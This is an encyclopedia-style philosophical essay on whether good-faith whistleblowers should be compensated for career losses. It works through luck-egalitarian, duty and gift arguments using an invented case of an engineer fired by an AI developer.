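# Should good-faith whistleblowers be compensated for career losses?

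## Whistleblowers, career losses and ways of paying for them

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Employers may respond by dismissing the whistleblower, holding back a promotion or cancelling shares, and other firms may be slow to hire someone with that history. Whether anyone owes whistleblowers money for these losses, and if so who owes it and how much, is a question in both moral philosophy and employment law. It has become pressing at companies that develop AI, where some employees who wanted to warn the public of dangers have had a lot of money at stake.

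### Whistleblowers and good faith

Definitions of a whistleblower differ in scope. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, describes someone who comes across wrongdoing at work and reports it to end a harmful policy, whether inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority or to the public through the media. *Whistleblowing*, teaching material from Oxford University Press, uses a narrower definition, in which the wrongdoing must be serious, the worker's belief in it must be justified, and she must report it to someone she is not authorised to contact. This excludes an engineer who goes to her own manager through the approved channel, though she may also lose her job, so the wider definition is more useful for discussing losses. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), declined to adopt a general definition and decides each claim on its circumstances. In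 that case it accepted the channel an employee had used even though his employer had done nothing illegal.

"Worker" also needs a broad reading. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), on people who report breaches of Union law, covers contractors, suppliers, volunteers, former staff and job candidates as well as employees. The European Union's stated reason is that these people depend economically on the organisation they report, through their work. On this reasoning, a bystander who reports the same breach needs no protection from retaliation, because they do not depend on the organisation in this way.

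Good faith means sincere belief in what one discloses, but courts have often required more. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights also considers whether the person sought personal advantage or held a grudge against the employer, and it does not accept good faith where the allegation rests on mere rumour. This combines tests of belief, motive and evidence, and a person can pass one and fail another. For example, a worker may sincerely believe a rumour that no sensible colleague would, or may hand over solid documents mainly because she detests her boss.

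Many legislators have therefore moved to a test of reasonable belief, which depends on whether the evidence available to the worker supported the claim. In the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, the British Parliament required a reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest and removed "in good faith" from the conditions for protection. A tribunal may still cut an award by up to 25% if the worker did not act in good faith, according to the Act's official commentary. European Union legislators went further and made motive irrelevant to protection. Their directive protects workers who are honestly mistaken but not those who knowingly report something false.

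### Retaliation and career loss

Retaliation is harm done to a worker because of a disclosure, most obviously dismissal. The European directive also lists suspension, demotion, withheld promotion and transfer of duties, and it covers any act or omission at work that harms the person and is closely linked to the report. Employers remain free to make decisions that the report did not prompt, so the two sides usually dispute the link. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited an unrelated complaint of sex discrimination, which she denies, and outsiders have little means of telling who is right.

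A career loss is the pay, shares, position or future earnings that a person would have had without the disclosure. Identifying one requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had kept quiet. A worker can suffer a career loss without retaliation if she resigns because she can no longer do the work in good conscience, or if her disclosure lowers the value of her shares in the company. An engineer whose colleagues bully her for a year while she is still paid on time has suffered retaliation but, so far, no career loss.

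Wages are the easiest loss to count, since payslips show what the person used to earn. Shares are harder to value. Workers have already earned their vested shares, though a contract may still restrict or cancel them, and would have received others only after more years in the job. If the company is private, there may be no market price for either. A bad reference or a place on an informal blacklist can do lasting damage to a whistleblower's prospects, which shows up as lower pay in later jobs. Whistleblowers also face legal costs, whether they sue or are sued. Harm to their health includes both the bills for treatment and the suffering itself. Legal costs and illness are not strictly career losses, but they follow from the same disclosure, so leaving them out would understate the harm to the whistleblower.

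### An invented example

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer earns $300,000 a year. She tells a regulator that the developer falsified a required safety test, and the developer fires her. She earns nothing for a year, then works for five years at $220,000 a year. She also loses $500,000 in shares and pays $60,000 in legal fees.

| Loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the year without work | 1 × $300,000 | $300,000 |
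| Lower pay in the next five years | 5 × ($300,000 − $220,000) | $400,000 |
| Shares | | $500,000 |
| Legal fees | | $60,000 |
| Total | 300,000 + 5 × 80,000 + 500,000 + 60,000 | $1,260,000 |

Her loss is $1.26 million before discounting, which adjusts for a dollar due in five years being worth less than a dollar today. Discounting at 3% a year, with each year's pay counted at the end of the year, would reduce the total to about $1.21 million.

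The total assumes that without the disclosure she would have kept her job for six more years with no rise in pay, that the shares would have held their value, and that from the seventh year she earns as much as she would have done anyway. It includes nothing for harm to her health. A lawyer for the developer would first attack the share figure, arguing that the falsified test would eventually have come to light and lowered the share price. Her own lawyer would point to the promotions she might have had. Wages make up $700,000 of the total, a little over half, so a remedy limited to lost pay would leave $560,000 of her losses uncompensated.

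### Protection, compensation, reward and prize

People who say that whistleblowers "should be looked after" may have any of four things in mind.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines protection from retaliation as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct or other wrongdoing in an organisation. If the developer had obeyed these safeguards, the engineer would still have her job and would have avoided most of the $1.26 million loss. Protection aims to prevent the loss, or to undo it by giving her the job back.

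Compensation applies when protection has failed or did not cover the whistleblower. The payment is based on her loss and leaves her no better off than if she had not made the disclosure. Full compensation for the engineer is $1.26 million. If she had started an equally good job the next day and kept her shares, it would cover only her legal fees, no matter how many lives her report had saved.

A reward, by contrast, depends on the value of the information or the size of the fine, not on what the whistleblower lost. Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing First-Of-Its-Kind Incentives And Protections For Privacy Whistleblowers* describes a California bill on privacy violations that would give the whistleblower between 15% and 33% of the fines collected. The bill would separately let a worker who suffers retaliation sue for reinstatement, lost pay and damages. Suppose the bill's percentages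 applied to the engineer's report. A $1 million fine would bring her between $150,000 and $330,000, far less than she lost, while a $100 million fine would bring her between $15 million and $33 million. At the 15% rate, the fine would have to reach $8.4 million for the reward to cover her loss.

A prize honours the act of whistleblowing. Its size does not depend on the whistleblower's losses or on the fine, so people with very different losses may receive the same sum.

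In practice, these labels are used inconsistently. The Republic of Korea's *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011) combines a ban on retaliation, a reward for reports that bring in public revenue, and "relief money" for treatment, moving house, litigation and lost wages. Most people would call relief money compensation. Yet Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, uses "compensation" for the payment that depends on recovered money, which is in effect a reward. Korea also offers something close to a prize. The authorities may pay up to 200 million won (about $152,000) for a report that served the public interest but recovered nothing, according to *Republic of Korea whistle blower reward programme* by UNODC, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime.

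### Why AI developers raise the question sharply

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares. The contract may let the employer cancel equity a worker has already earned, which it could not easily do with salary already paid, so the employer can still have leverage over the worker after the job ends. Sayidali and colleagues cite Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. In the invented case, shares account for 40% of the loss.

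The other difficulty is that some of the dangers that worry AI workers break no law, and many existing statutes protect only people who report illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy is plainly taking a risk, but might violate no statute. Sayidali and colleagues raise the same problem with risks that are "not yet illegal", and they favour protecting anyone who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. A federal bill along these lines was still pending after an attempt to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

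Suppose, in the engineer's case, that no law required the safety test and the developer had only promised it in a published policy. Her loss would still be $1.26 million, and the danger to the public might be just as great. But there might be no fine from which to pay a reward, and in many places no rule against dismissing her. Compensation is the only payment whose amount would stay the same, because it is based on her loss. Officials, meanwhile, are inviting reports like hers. In September 2026 New York's attorney general urged AI workers to disclose "unsafe or illegal" practices through a confidential portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

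### Who might pay, and on what grounds

The employer is the most obvious party to pay for a whistleblower's career losses, since it usually caused them. The state could pay instead, out of taxes or the fines it collects. So could the people whom the disclosure spared from harm. These may be one firm's customers if the report concerns a contaminated food, or nearly everyone if it concerns a powerful AI system, in which case taxation is the only workable way to collect from them. If nobody pays, the whistleblower bears the whole loss, often together with a family that had no say. The party that pays first need not bear the final cost. Under the Korean statute, a public commission can pay relief money to the whistleblower and then take over her claim for the same losses, up to the amount it has paid.

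Each candidate has a line of argument behind it:

- Opponents of compensation hold that a worker who speaks out knowing the price has accepted it, or has only done her duty, so the loss is hers to bear.
- Luck egalitarians, who think it unjust to be worse off than others through luck but not through choices one is responsible for, can argue that a person should not end up worse off for having rescued others at her own cost.
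- Corrective justice, the principle that whoever wrongfully causes a loss should repair it, makes compensation a debt of the employer.
- An argument from fairness to the public holds that those who gain from a warning should not leave its cost with the person who gave it.
- Defenders of rewards would pay for what the information is worth and disregard the loss.

People disagree about compensation partly because they disagree about why whistleblowing is right. On the harm-preventing view, described in the Oxford University Press material, the engineer is justified because she starts a process that averts serious harm, which makes her look like a rescuer. The philosopher Michael Davis holds instead that most whistleblowers are deeply involved in what they reveal, and that their obligation to speak comes from complicity in the wrongdoing. If the engineer had signed off on earlier falsified tests,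 then on Davis's account she would be making up for her own part in the wrongdoing, and her claim to compensation would be weaker. Boot questions whether whistleblowers have a duty to speak, since employers treat them so harshly that disclosure may be supererogatory, meaning morally good but beyond what duty requires.

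## The case against compensation

An opponent of compensation can accept that the engineer was right to go to the regulator and still deny that anyone owes her money. The opponent may say that she chose the loss, that she only did her duty, or that she made the public a gift. The same disclosure cannot be both a duty and a gift of this kind, which goes beyond duty, but the opponent can reject compensation in either case. If reporting was her duty, she earned nothing by doing it, and if it was more than her duty, the money she lost was part of the gift.

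### The argument from choice

This argument rests on luck egalitarianism. *When bad things happen to good people* (Thaysen and Albertsen, 2016) states the standard principle that a distribution is just if and only if differences between people's positions reflect only differences in how they have exercised responsibility. So if two people start out equal and one becomes poorer through a choice she is responsible for, the result is just. *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism* (Tan, 2008) gives the underlying idea that treating people as moral equals means expecting each to bear the burdens of her own choices.

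Luck can affect the results of a choice, so luck egalitarians need to say which results count as chosen. Most use the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is how "deliberate and calculated gambles" turn out, where the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the examples of going blind from a genetic condition, which is bad brute luck, and winning the lottery, which is good option luck. Someone who could have bought affordable insurance against blindness and decided not to has taken a gamble, so if she goes blind, her poverty afterwards reflects bad option luck even though the blindness itself does not.

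Dworkin would not compensate gambling losses because he thinks people should bear the burden of the life they choose, measured by what others give up so that they can live it. A cautious person gives up the chance of winning in exchange for safety. If the state taxed winners to refund losers, it would take away the gains that led people to gamble.

Thaysen and Albertsen do not discuss whistleblowers, but the standard principle is easy to apply to the engineer. She knew that the developer might fire her and cancel her shares, and she could have kept her job and her shares by saying nothing. Her loss is therefore bad option luck, and the gap between her and her silent colleagues reflects only their different choices. Under the standard principle that gap is just, so she has no claim of justice to compensation.

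A whistleblower can hardly be surprised by career losses. *Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007) cites interviews by the sociologists Rothschild and Miethe, in which two thirds of the whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire. A whistleblower could also have avoided these losses by staying silent, since by definition they result from her whistleblowing.

The argument is more complicated when silence is also dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% risk of losing a crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to flooding. His choice makes so little difference that a loss would be mostly brute luck. Whistleblowers can be in a similar position. Rothschild and Miethe found that workers who stay silent may become scapegoats when the misconduct comes out. Suppose the engineer had faced a 60% chance of losing the same $1.26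 million if she kept quiet. Her expected loss from silence would have been $756,000, and speaking out would have added $504,000. Compensation for the disclosure should cover at most the $504,000, because only that part is a cost of the disclosure, but that is also the part she chose.

Some whistleblowers would answer that they had no real choice. Rothschild and Miethe call many of them "reluctant dissenters", carried along by events over which they feel little control. The philosopher G. A. Cohen considered a related case, a religious believer who feels guilt because of a faith he did not choose. Cohen thought the believer could not claim compensation, because he would not give up the faith if he could, and the guilt is bound up with it. The same seems true of an engineer who would not want to be rid of her conscience. The comparison fits a sleepless night over the falsified test, but it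 fits her dismissal poorly, because the developer chose to fire her, whereas the believer's guilt is part of his commitment.

The main problem with the argument is that it treats rescuers like gamblers. In Thaysen and Albertsen's case Brick, a brick is about to hit a passer-by, and a bystander pushes him clear, knowing that it will hit her instead. She is responsible for being hit, so on the standard principle she has no claim to compensation. Eyal's *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice* (2007) compares two neighbours during a fire. Hero leaves his own house to burn while he saves a baby next door. Inconsiderate hears the baby but runs to protect his own empty house. The houses suffer similar damage, and neither man could have bought insurance. On the standard principle, Hero has had bad option luck and Inconsiderate bad brute luck, so it would be just for the government to rebuild Inconsiderate's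 house and leave Hero with nothing. At the AI developer, Inconsiderate's counterpart would be a colleague who knew about the falsified test, kept quiet to protect his shares and lost them anyway when the scandal broke. The principle implies that he has a better claim to compensation than the engineer, which is hard to believe.

Dworkin's own reason for leaving losses uncompensated does not apply to these cases either. A gambler who loses had a chance of winning, which the cautious person gave up. Unless a reward was on offer, the engineer had no chance of gain for herself, and the gain went to other people.

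Defenders of the standard principle can accept the verdict on Hero but say that he should receive help out of charity or gratitude, though not as a matter of justice. Dworkin's supporters respond similarly to the case of a badly injured motorcyclist who chose to ride without a helmet. Tan applies luck egalitarianism only to the distribution of goods above basic needs, so a whistleblower who could no longer feed her children would have a claim on other grounds. These replies make the view less harsh, but they would give nothing to the engineer, who soon earns $220,000 a year. Eyal, like Thaysen and Albertsen, thinks it better to revise the principle.

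The argument from choice also needs a premise about how much of the cost a chooser must bear. Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in *Luck egalitarianism*, give the example of Agnes, who is hurt while rescuing her neighbour from a burning house. Even if her injury is option luck, it remains open whether she should pay all her medical bills, or repay her employer for the weeks she cannot work. Under what they call contextualism, she must bear whatever consequences happen to follow in the world as it is. On a rival view, she must bear only the consequences she deserves, and since the rescue was praiseworthy, she probably deserves to have her bills paid. The engineer must bear the full $1.26 million only if something close to contextualism is true.

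### The argument from duty

People are not normally entitled to compensation for doing their duty. A borrower who repays a loan cannot claim the money back, and a factory owner who stops poisoning a river cannot charge the town for his lost profits. If the engineer had a duty to expose the falsified test, she too may have no claim to compensation for her career losses.

In *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, Delmas (2014) argues that citizens have a duty to report wrongdoing even where no law requires it. Her example is a person who ignores an alert about a missing child despite having information that could help the police. Other people would rightly blame this person for failing in a duty. Delmas sets two conditions for a duty to report to the authorities: the conduct must be genuinely wrong, and the authorities must be willing and able to hold wrongdoers to account. If the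 authorities are unreliable, she thinks citizens must tell the public instead, even at some risk. The engineer's case meets both conditions if her regulator is competent.

Delmas adds that motives may affect how much praise a person deserves but do not affect whether the duty exists. If so, a sincere whistleblower and a spiteful one have the same duty, and good faith alone does not entitle a whistleblower to compensation for fulfilling it. The argument also does not depend on legal enforcement. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010), in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, consider a moral duty to blow the whistle defensible but think writing one into law is not feasible.

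Michael Davis's complicity account gives the argument a stronger form. *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis 1996) argues that the harm-preventing view does not fit what we know about whistleblowers. Davis tested his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer whose testimony to the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger came too late to save the crew. On Davis's account, as CIO Wiki quotes it, an employee must publicly reveal what she knows about serious wrongdoing when her work "will contribute" to it unless she does. Suppose the engineer's work helps the developer sell a model whose safety test she knows is false. Each day of silence makes her more of a participant. By reporting, she stops taking part in a wrong, much as the factory owner does when he stops poisoning the river.

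Davis's account covers only people still working at the firm. It excludes someone who resigns and speaks out a month later, although she may lose just as much money.

The usual reply is that a duty to act does not settle who should bear the resulting loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who must save a person from a burning house at the risk of moderate burns. The rescuer was already worse off than the person she saves, and her burns need expensive treatment. It is implausible that her duty to go in means the extra inequality is in no way unjust. Public institutions often treat the question of whether someone has a duty separately from the question of who should bear the loss. Delmas lists jury service among our civic duties, and it remains a duty even though courts in England pay jurors an allowance for lost earnings.

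A duty can also fall on someone by accident. The engineer has to report the falsified test because she happened to see the results. A colleague may care just as much about public safety but have no duty to report because he doesn't know about the falsification. Opponents of compensation therefore need a separate reason why the engineer should also bear the career losses.

Davis's account gives such a reason if the engineer knowingly signed off on earlier false tests. But suppose she found out yesterday that her managers had been using her honest work to support a fraud. Her complicity is then a reason for her to stop, but because other people created it without her knowledge, it is a much weaker reason for her to bear the career losses herself.

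### The argument from gift

Boot suggests that disclosure may require so much sacrifice that nobody has a duty to make it. If so, an opponent of compensation can argue that disclosure is a gift. A man who gives $1,000 to a hospital cannot later ask for it back. He was free to keep the money, and a refund would cancel the gift. In the same way, the engineer was free to keep quiet. She gave the public a warning that cost her $1.26 million, and full repayment would mean that she had given up no money. Some writers go further and treat hardship as part of what makes whistleblowers admirable. Bouville discusses one who calls them "saints of secular culture" and objects that this is like welcoming evil because it gives people something to forgive.

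Rescue cases again count against the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy changes its burning-house example so that the risk of severe burns is high enough to make the rescue optional, and still finds it implausible that the rescuer's extra disadvantage is just. Most people would be shocked if a city refused to treat her burns on the ground that they were part of her gift.

The comparison with the hospital donor fails because the hospital receives the $1,000 that the donor gives up, whereas nobody receives the rescuer's burns. The public receives the engineer's warning but not the $1.26 million she loses. Part of that loss benefits the developer, which no longer has to honour $500,000 of shares. If her whole loss were a gift, the company that falsified the test would be one of the recipients, which she surely did not intend.

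An opponent of compensation can argue that the whistleblower foresaw her losses and accepted them, but accepting a loss is different from giving up any claim to recover it. Someone who chooses to pay for a stranger's ambulance may still ask for the money back. A whistleblower can choose to waive compensation, and then nobody owes her anything, but she does not waive it just by going to a regulator.

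### How compensation changes the duty

Whether the engineer had a duty to blow the whistle depends partly on how much she would have to sacrifice. Thaysen and Albertsen note that a rescue can become supererogatory, meaning good but not required, when the sacrifice is large enough. Martin and Schinzinger, whose engineering ethics textbook Bouville criticises, take the same view of whistleblowing and mention obligations to family and the right to pursue a career. Bouville replies that this makes whistleblowing mandatory except when it is not. His objection seems too strong. In Delmas's terms the duty is *pro tanto*, which means that it normally decides the matter but can be outweighed, so it can give way without contradiction when fulfilling it would be ruinous.

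Writers disagree about how much sacrifice a duty to help others can require. BMJ's *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue* (2014) questions whether the duty of rescue covers only rescues that demand very little of the rescuer, and raises physicians' duties to warn as a test. According to Bouville, the business ethicist Richard De George does not consider what the employee stands to lose when he distinguishes permissible from mandatory whistleblowing. One of De George's conditions, according to The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*, is that the firm will do serious harm to employees or the public.

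Suppose morality requires the engineer to accept a loss of up to $200,000 to expose the falsified test. Because she would lose $1.26 million, she has no duty to speak out. If she could count on compensation for 90% of that loss, she would lose only $126,000 and would have a duty to speak. She would have that duty as long as compensation covered at least $1.06 million, or about 84% of her loss. The promise has to be reliable, because a worker who expects years of litigation before any payment still faces most of the loss when she decides.

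Without compensation, a worker could stay silent with a clear conscience. She might reasonably object that, once compensation is offered, others may blame her for staying silent even though the payment may not cover the strain of a court case or the loss of friends at work. This is a reason to compensate more kinds of harm and to be slow to blame people whom compensation would not fully protect. It is a weak reason for paying nothing, since leaving workers exposed to ruin is a poor way to protect their freedom to stay silent, and the public would hear fewer warnings. But the benefit of more warnings is only a reason to promise compensation in advance, and does not establish that anyone owes money to a person who has already spoken without such a promise.

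It also creates a problem for opponents of compensation. Suppose a government promises to cover the engineer's loss, she reports because she now has a duty to, and the government then refuses to pay because she only did her duty. Without the promise, her loss would have excused her from reporting, so she had the duty only because of the promise. The argument from duty can therefore apply only where she would have had to report even without compensation. In many such cases the loss is small, so there is little to compensate. The important exceptions are cases of complicity and cases where the danger is so great that even a ruined career would not excuse silence.

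### What follows for the engineer

According to the argument from choice, the engineer should bear every loss that she should have anticipated. If the developer had promised in writing never to cancel vested shares, she might say that she had no reason to expect to lose them, and the argument would then apply only to the other $760,000. To reject the argument for that amount too, a supporter of compensation must deny either that a free choice makes the resulting disadvantage just, regardless of the choice's purpose, or that people must bear all the losses that result from their choices.

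If the $200,000 limit is right and the whistleblower had no part in the fraud, the argument from duty does not apply to her. If the falsified test concealed a danger to thousands of lives, the limit would be much higher, and she might have had a duty to speak no matter how much she lost. Anyone who favors compensating her would then have to deny that people who have a duty must also bear the cost of fulfilling it. That is easy to deny if she discovered the fraud by chance, but much harder if she helped commit it.

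If the whistleblower had no duty to report, the opponent of compensation is left with the argument from gift. A supporter then only has to deny that accepting a loss means giving up any claim to repayment. This premise is the easiest to reject, because it fails in ordinary cases such as the stranger's ambulance. The argument from choice is the hardest to answer, because many people accept its principle for gamblers, and a supporter has to explain why it should not apply to whistleblowers.

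## Luck egalitarian arguments for compensation

A luck egalitarian who wants to compensate the engineer has to explain why she has a claim to money for a loss she knowingly risked. Thaysen and Albertsen answer that a rescuer can have such a claim because, if she had done nothing, the harm would have fallen on someone else. Neither they nor the philosophers with rival proposals discuss whistleblowers, so applying their theories to the engineer is an extension, and the theories sometimes fit her case poorly.

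### Creating a disadvantage and moving it

Thaysen and Albertsen distinguish two kinds of responsibility. A person is responsible for creating a disadvantage if her action leaves somebody worse off when otherwise nobody would have been. She is responsible for distributing a disadvantage if her action makes it fall on one person instead of another. Someone who builds a house on an active volcano creates her own disadvantage. She did not cause the eruption, but it would not have destroyed anyone's house if she had built elsewhere. In Brick, the bystander who pushes a passer-by out of the brick's path and is hit instead only distributes a disadvantage, because the brick would otherwise have hit the passer-by.

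Under their revised principle, a distribution is just if and only if differences between people's positions reflect only differences in how responsible they are for creating advantages and disadvantages. The bystander did not create the disadvantage, so her choice to bear it does not affect her claim to compensation.

They think two features of Brick make her claim compelling. The rescue is a good thing to do, and compensating her costs other people nothing extra. The passer-by was not to blame for the danger, so if the brick had hit him, the community would have had to pay for his head injury instead of hers.

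Thaysen and Albertsen use a case called Money to test whether the revised principle also works for gains. Robert and John are the only people in the world, and a bag of unowned money lies on the ground. If John does not pick it up, a robot will transfer the money to Robert's account. John leaves it there. On the standard principle, Robert may keep all the money, because John could have taken it and chose not to. On the revised principle, they should split it, because neither of them created it and one of them would have got it whatever John did. Thaysen and Albertsen say that anyone who accepts their verdict in Brick must also accept this one. Some readers will find this hard to accept, because John could easily have picked up the money.

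When the developer cancels the engineer's $500,000 in shares, their value passes to the other shareholders. By the reasoning in Money, the other shareholders are not entitled to this gain just because she could have kept her shares by staying silent. Her claim is stronger than John's because she had worked for the shares, while he had done nothing to earn the money.

In Redirection, a construction worker called Culpable has built so sloppily that a brick is falling towards Victim. A third person pushes Culpable into Victim, so that the brick hits Culpable instead. Culpable did not choose to take the blow but did create the danger, and Thaysen and Albertsen think that justice requires no compensation. They add that the law should still forbid such vigilantism. Similarly, if a disclosure leads to fines and lost sales for an AI developer, the developer has no claim to compensation, since these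 losses result from a danger it created. But if the engineer's report halves the value of shares held by innocent employees, they suffer a loss they did nothing to cause, although part of that value depended on a false test.

The principle has an odd result for real gambles. Immanuel and Gottfried bet their wigs on a coin toss, and Gottfried wins both. The toss created nothing and only moved a wig, so the just outcome is for each man to have his own wig back. Thaysen and Albertsen accept this but see no decisive reason to undo the bet. Undoing bets would make gambling pointless, so both men in effect refused compensation in advance by taking part, whereas the engineer did not refuse compensation by going to the regulator.

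They also offer a test of when such an injustice calls for action. There is decisive reason to offer a rescuer compensation whenever there would be decisive reason to compensate someone exactly like her who had not chosen to take the harm. For example, the developer might have suspected the wrong person and fired a colleague who had said nothing. If the state ought to compensate that colleague for his loss, it ought to compensate the engineer for hers.

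### How much of the loss counts

The revised principle does not always support full compensation, because a rescuer may create part of her own disadvantage. Thaysen and Albertsen describe three kinds of inefficient rescue in which this happens.

A rescue is absolutely inefficient if the rescuer loses more than she saves the victim from losing. The extreme case is a failed rescue, which prevents none of the victim's loss.

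A rescue is intra-personally inefficient if the rescuer could have saved the victim with a smaller loss to herself. Perhaps the engineer could have spent $60,000 on legal advice and sent the test results through a confidential portal, and the regulator would have acted just as quickly. If she instead gave her name for no reason and lost $1.26 million, she created $1.2 million of the disadvantage herself. But an anonymous report does not count as an alternative if the regulator would have ignored it.

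A rescue is inter-personally inefficient if someone else would have carried it out with less loss to themselves. An example is running into a burning house to save a baby when firemen have arrived and would have saved the baby without getting hurt. A rescue is not inefficient merely because someone else could have done it. A colleague close to retirement might have been able to report the falsified test and lose only a tenth as much, but this does not weaken the engineer's claim if the colleague was going to keep quiet.

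In each case, the rescuer bears the excess only if she could reasonably have foreseen that the rescue would be inefficient. Otherwise the excess is bad luck, and she has a claim to compensation for all of it. Thaysen and Albertsen expect that rescuers will often be unable to foresee it, especially when they must guess instantly whether someone else will step in. The engineer has more time, perhaps weeks, but she cannot easily find out whether a colleague is about to report the test, because asking could expose them both.

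The foreseeability rule can also deny compensation to someone who did some good. In one example, a brick hits a woman through her own fault, and her cry of pain makes a passer-by stop just before a second brick would have hit him. She has no claim to compensation because she could not have foreseen that she would save him. The equivalent at the developer would be an employee who leaks a memo to embarrass a rival, loses his job, and happens to alert the regulator to a danger he knew nothing about.

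The claim to compensation does not depend on whether the rescue was a duty. Thaysen and Albertsen suspect that people who would deny compensation for optional rescues are picturing absolutely inefficient ones. They argue that such rescues are obligatory only if the rescuer put the victim in danger, in which case the rescuer has usually created her own disadvantage. A whistleblower who knowingly signed off on earlier false tests would fall under this exception and have little or no claim, much as she would on Davis's complicity account.

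### The engineer's disclosure in numbers

Applying the theory means comparing the engineer's loss with the harm she prevents. Suppose her evidence indicates that the developer's model has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident, and that disclosure would cut the chance to 4%. She would then prevent 6% of $50 million, or $3 million, in expected harm. This exceeds her loss of $1.26 million, so she can claim the whole loss. If disclosure would cut the chance only to 9%, it would prevent $500,000 in expected harm. She can then claim $500,000 and must bear the foreseeable excess of $760,000 herself.

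| Risk after disclosure | Expected harm prevented | Compensation | Loss she bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $3,000,000 | $1,260,000 | $0 |
| 7% | $1,500,000 | $1,260,000 | $0 |
| 8% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $260,000 |
| 9% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $760,000 |

Each percentage point of risk is worth $500,000, so the disclosure must remove about 2.5 points to support full compensation. Her claim depends on what she could foresee when she acted. If she had good reason to expect a cut to 4%, but the regulator bungled its inspection and the risk fell only to 9%, she still has a claim to the full $1.26 million. She also has that claim if she had good reason to expect nothing worse than a written warning.

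Using expected harm is an interpretation of the theory. In Brick, the victim's injury is certain unless someone acts, whereas the engineer only reduces a risk. If she cuts it from 10% to 4%, she has only a 6% chance of preventing an accident. In the other 94% of cases, either no accident would have happened anyway or one happens despite her report, and her disclosure would count, on a literal reading, as a failed rescue. She could foresee that this was the likely result, so she would have to bear her whole loss. If no accident happened, nobody could tell afterwards whether she had prevented one. The literal reading would therefore deny compensation to almost everyone who warns of a rare disaster, so the expected-harm reading seems clearly better.

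Spafford makes a more general version of this criticism in *Luck Egalitarianism without Moral Tyranny*. Thaysen and Albertsen's theory leaves out expected value. A person might choose the option that is best on average given her evidence, and then be unlucky. If the bad result was foreseeable, she may be responsible for it under their theory, even though it was not the result to expect. Spafford would instead use the probabilities that a person should have assigned given her evidence, with an allowance for anyone who, through no fault of her own, could not assess that evidence.

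Knight (2021), in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, gives another reason to avoid a yes-or-no test of foreseeability. He imagines two people, Megan and Melissa, who suffer the same injury from a meteorite. Megan's risk of being hit was just low enough to count as unforeseeable, and Melissa's was slightly higher. A yes-or-no test gives Megan full compensation and Melissa nothing, even if their risks were 0.00049 and 0.0005. Knight directs this argument at standard luck egalitarians, but the foreseeability rule for rescues has the same problem. If disclosure reduces the risk only to 9%, a tiny difference in how predictable this was could decide who bears $760,000. If compensation depends on expected harm instead, a small change in the engineer's evidence changes her compensation only slightly.

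Comparing losses in dollars also involves a choice about what to count. Thaysen and Albertsen leave open whether justice concerns money, welfare or something else. A $50 million accident might cost fifty million people a dollar each, or it might ruin fifty families. Spafford objects that, on the most natural reading, they consider only the total amount of disadvantage and ignore how it is spread. If a heavy loss to one person is worse than the same sum spread thinly, the engineer's lost career could outweigh $3 million of thinly spread harm, and preventing that harm would count as inefficient. It would be perverse to pay her less because her loss hurts more, so we should choose the measure carefully.

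The revised principle may even support more than compensation. Thaysen and Albertsen regard any payment that leaves a rescuer better off than before as a reward, but they also think people may keep advantages they are responsible for creating. A gold miner, for instance, may keep the profits due to her digging, but not those due to the gold's existence. Spafford takes creating an advantage to mean leaving more total advantage than there would otherwise have been. By that measure, the engineer who cuts the risk to 4% creates $1.74 million, which is the $3 million of prevented harm minus her own loss. Thaysen and Albertsen do not draw this conclusion about rescuers. Spafford rejects even the miner's share because she was lucky to be the one who could dig, and the engineer was similarly lucky to see the test results.

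### A loss that the employer imposes

In Brick, somebody was going to get hurt, whereas nobody at the AI developer had to lose a job. The accident would have harmed its victims' health or property, but the engineer loses pay and shares because the developer chose to punish her. Her loss is a new harm imposed by her employer rather than one she took over from the victims.

The two harms can be compared even though they differ in kind. Thaysen and Albertsen say we should compare how much the rescuer and the victim would each lose of whatever justice is meant to equalise. On this measure, a rescuer's burns can count as a smaller loss than the death she saved a baby from.

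The developer's choice is a bigger problem. Spafford discusses an objection by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti about a reckless motorcyclist who crashes without a helmet. Many luck egalitarians assume that she must bear whatever she loses. But her losses depend on whether a passer-by helps her, ignores her or takes her motorcycle, and it seems wrong for a stranger's whim to determine what she can claim.

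The same problem arises when the engineer's disclosure cuts the risk only to 9%. If the developer fires her but honours her shares, she loses $760,000 and bears $260,000 of it. If the developer also cancels the shares, she bears $760,000, so the developer would make her answerable for another $500,000 by being more vindictive.

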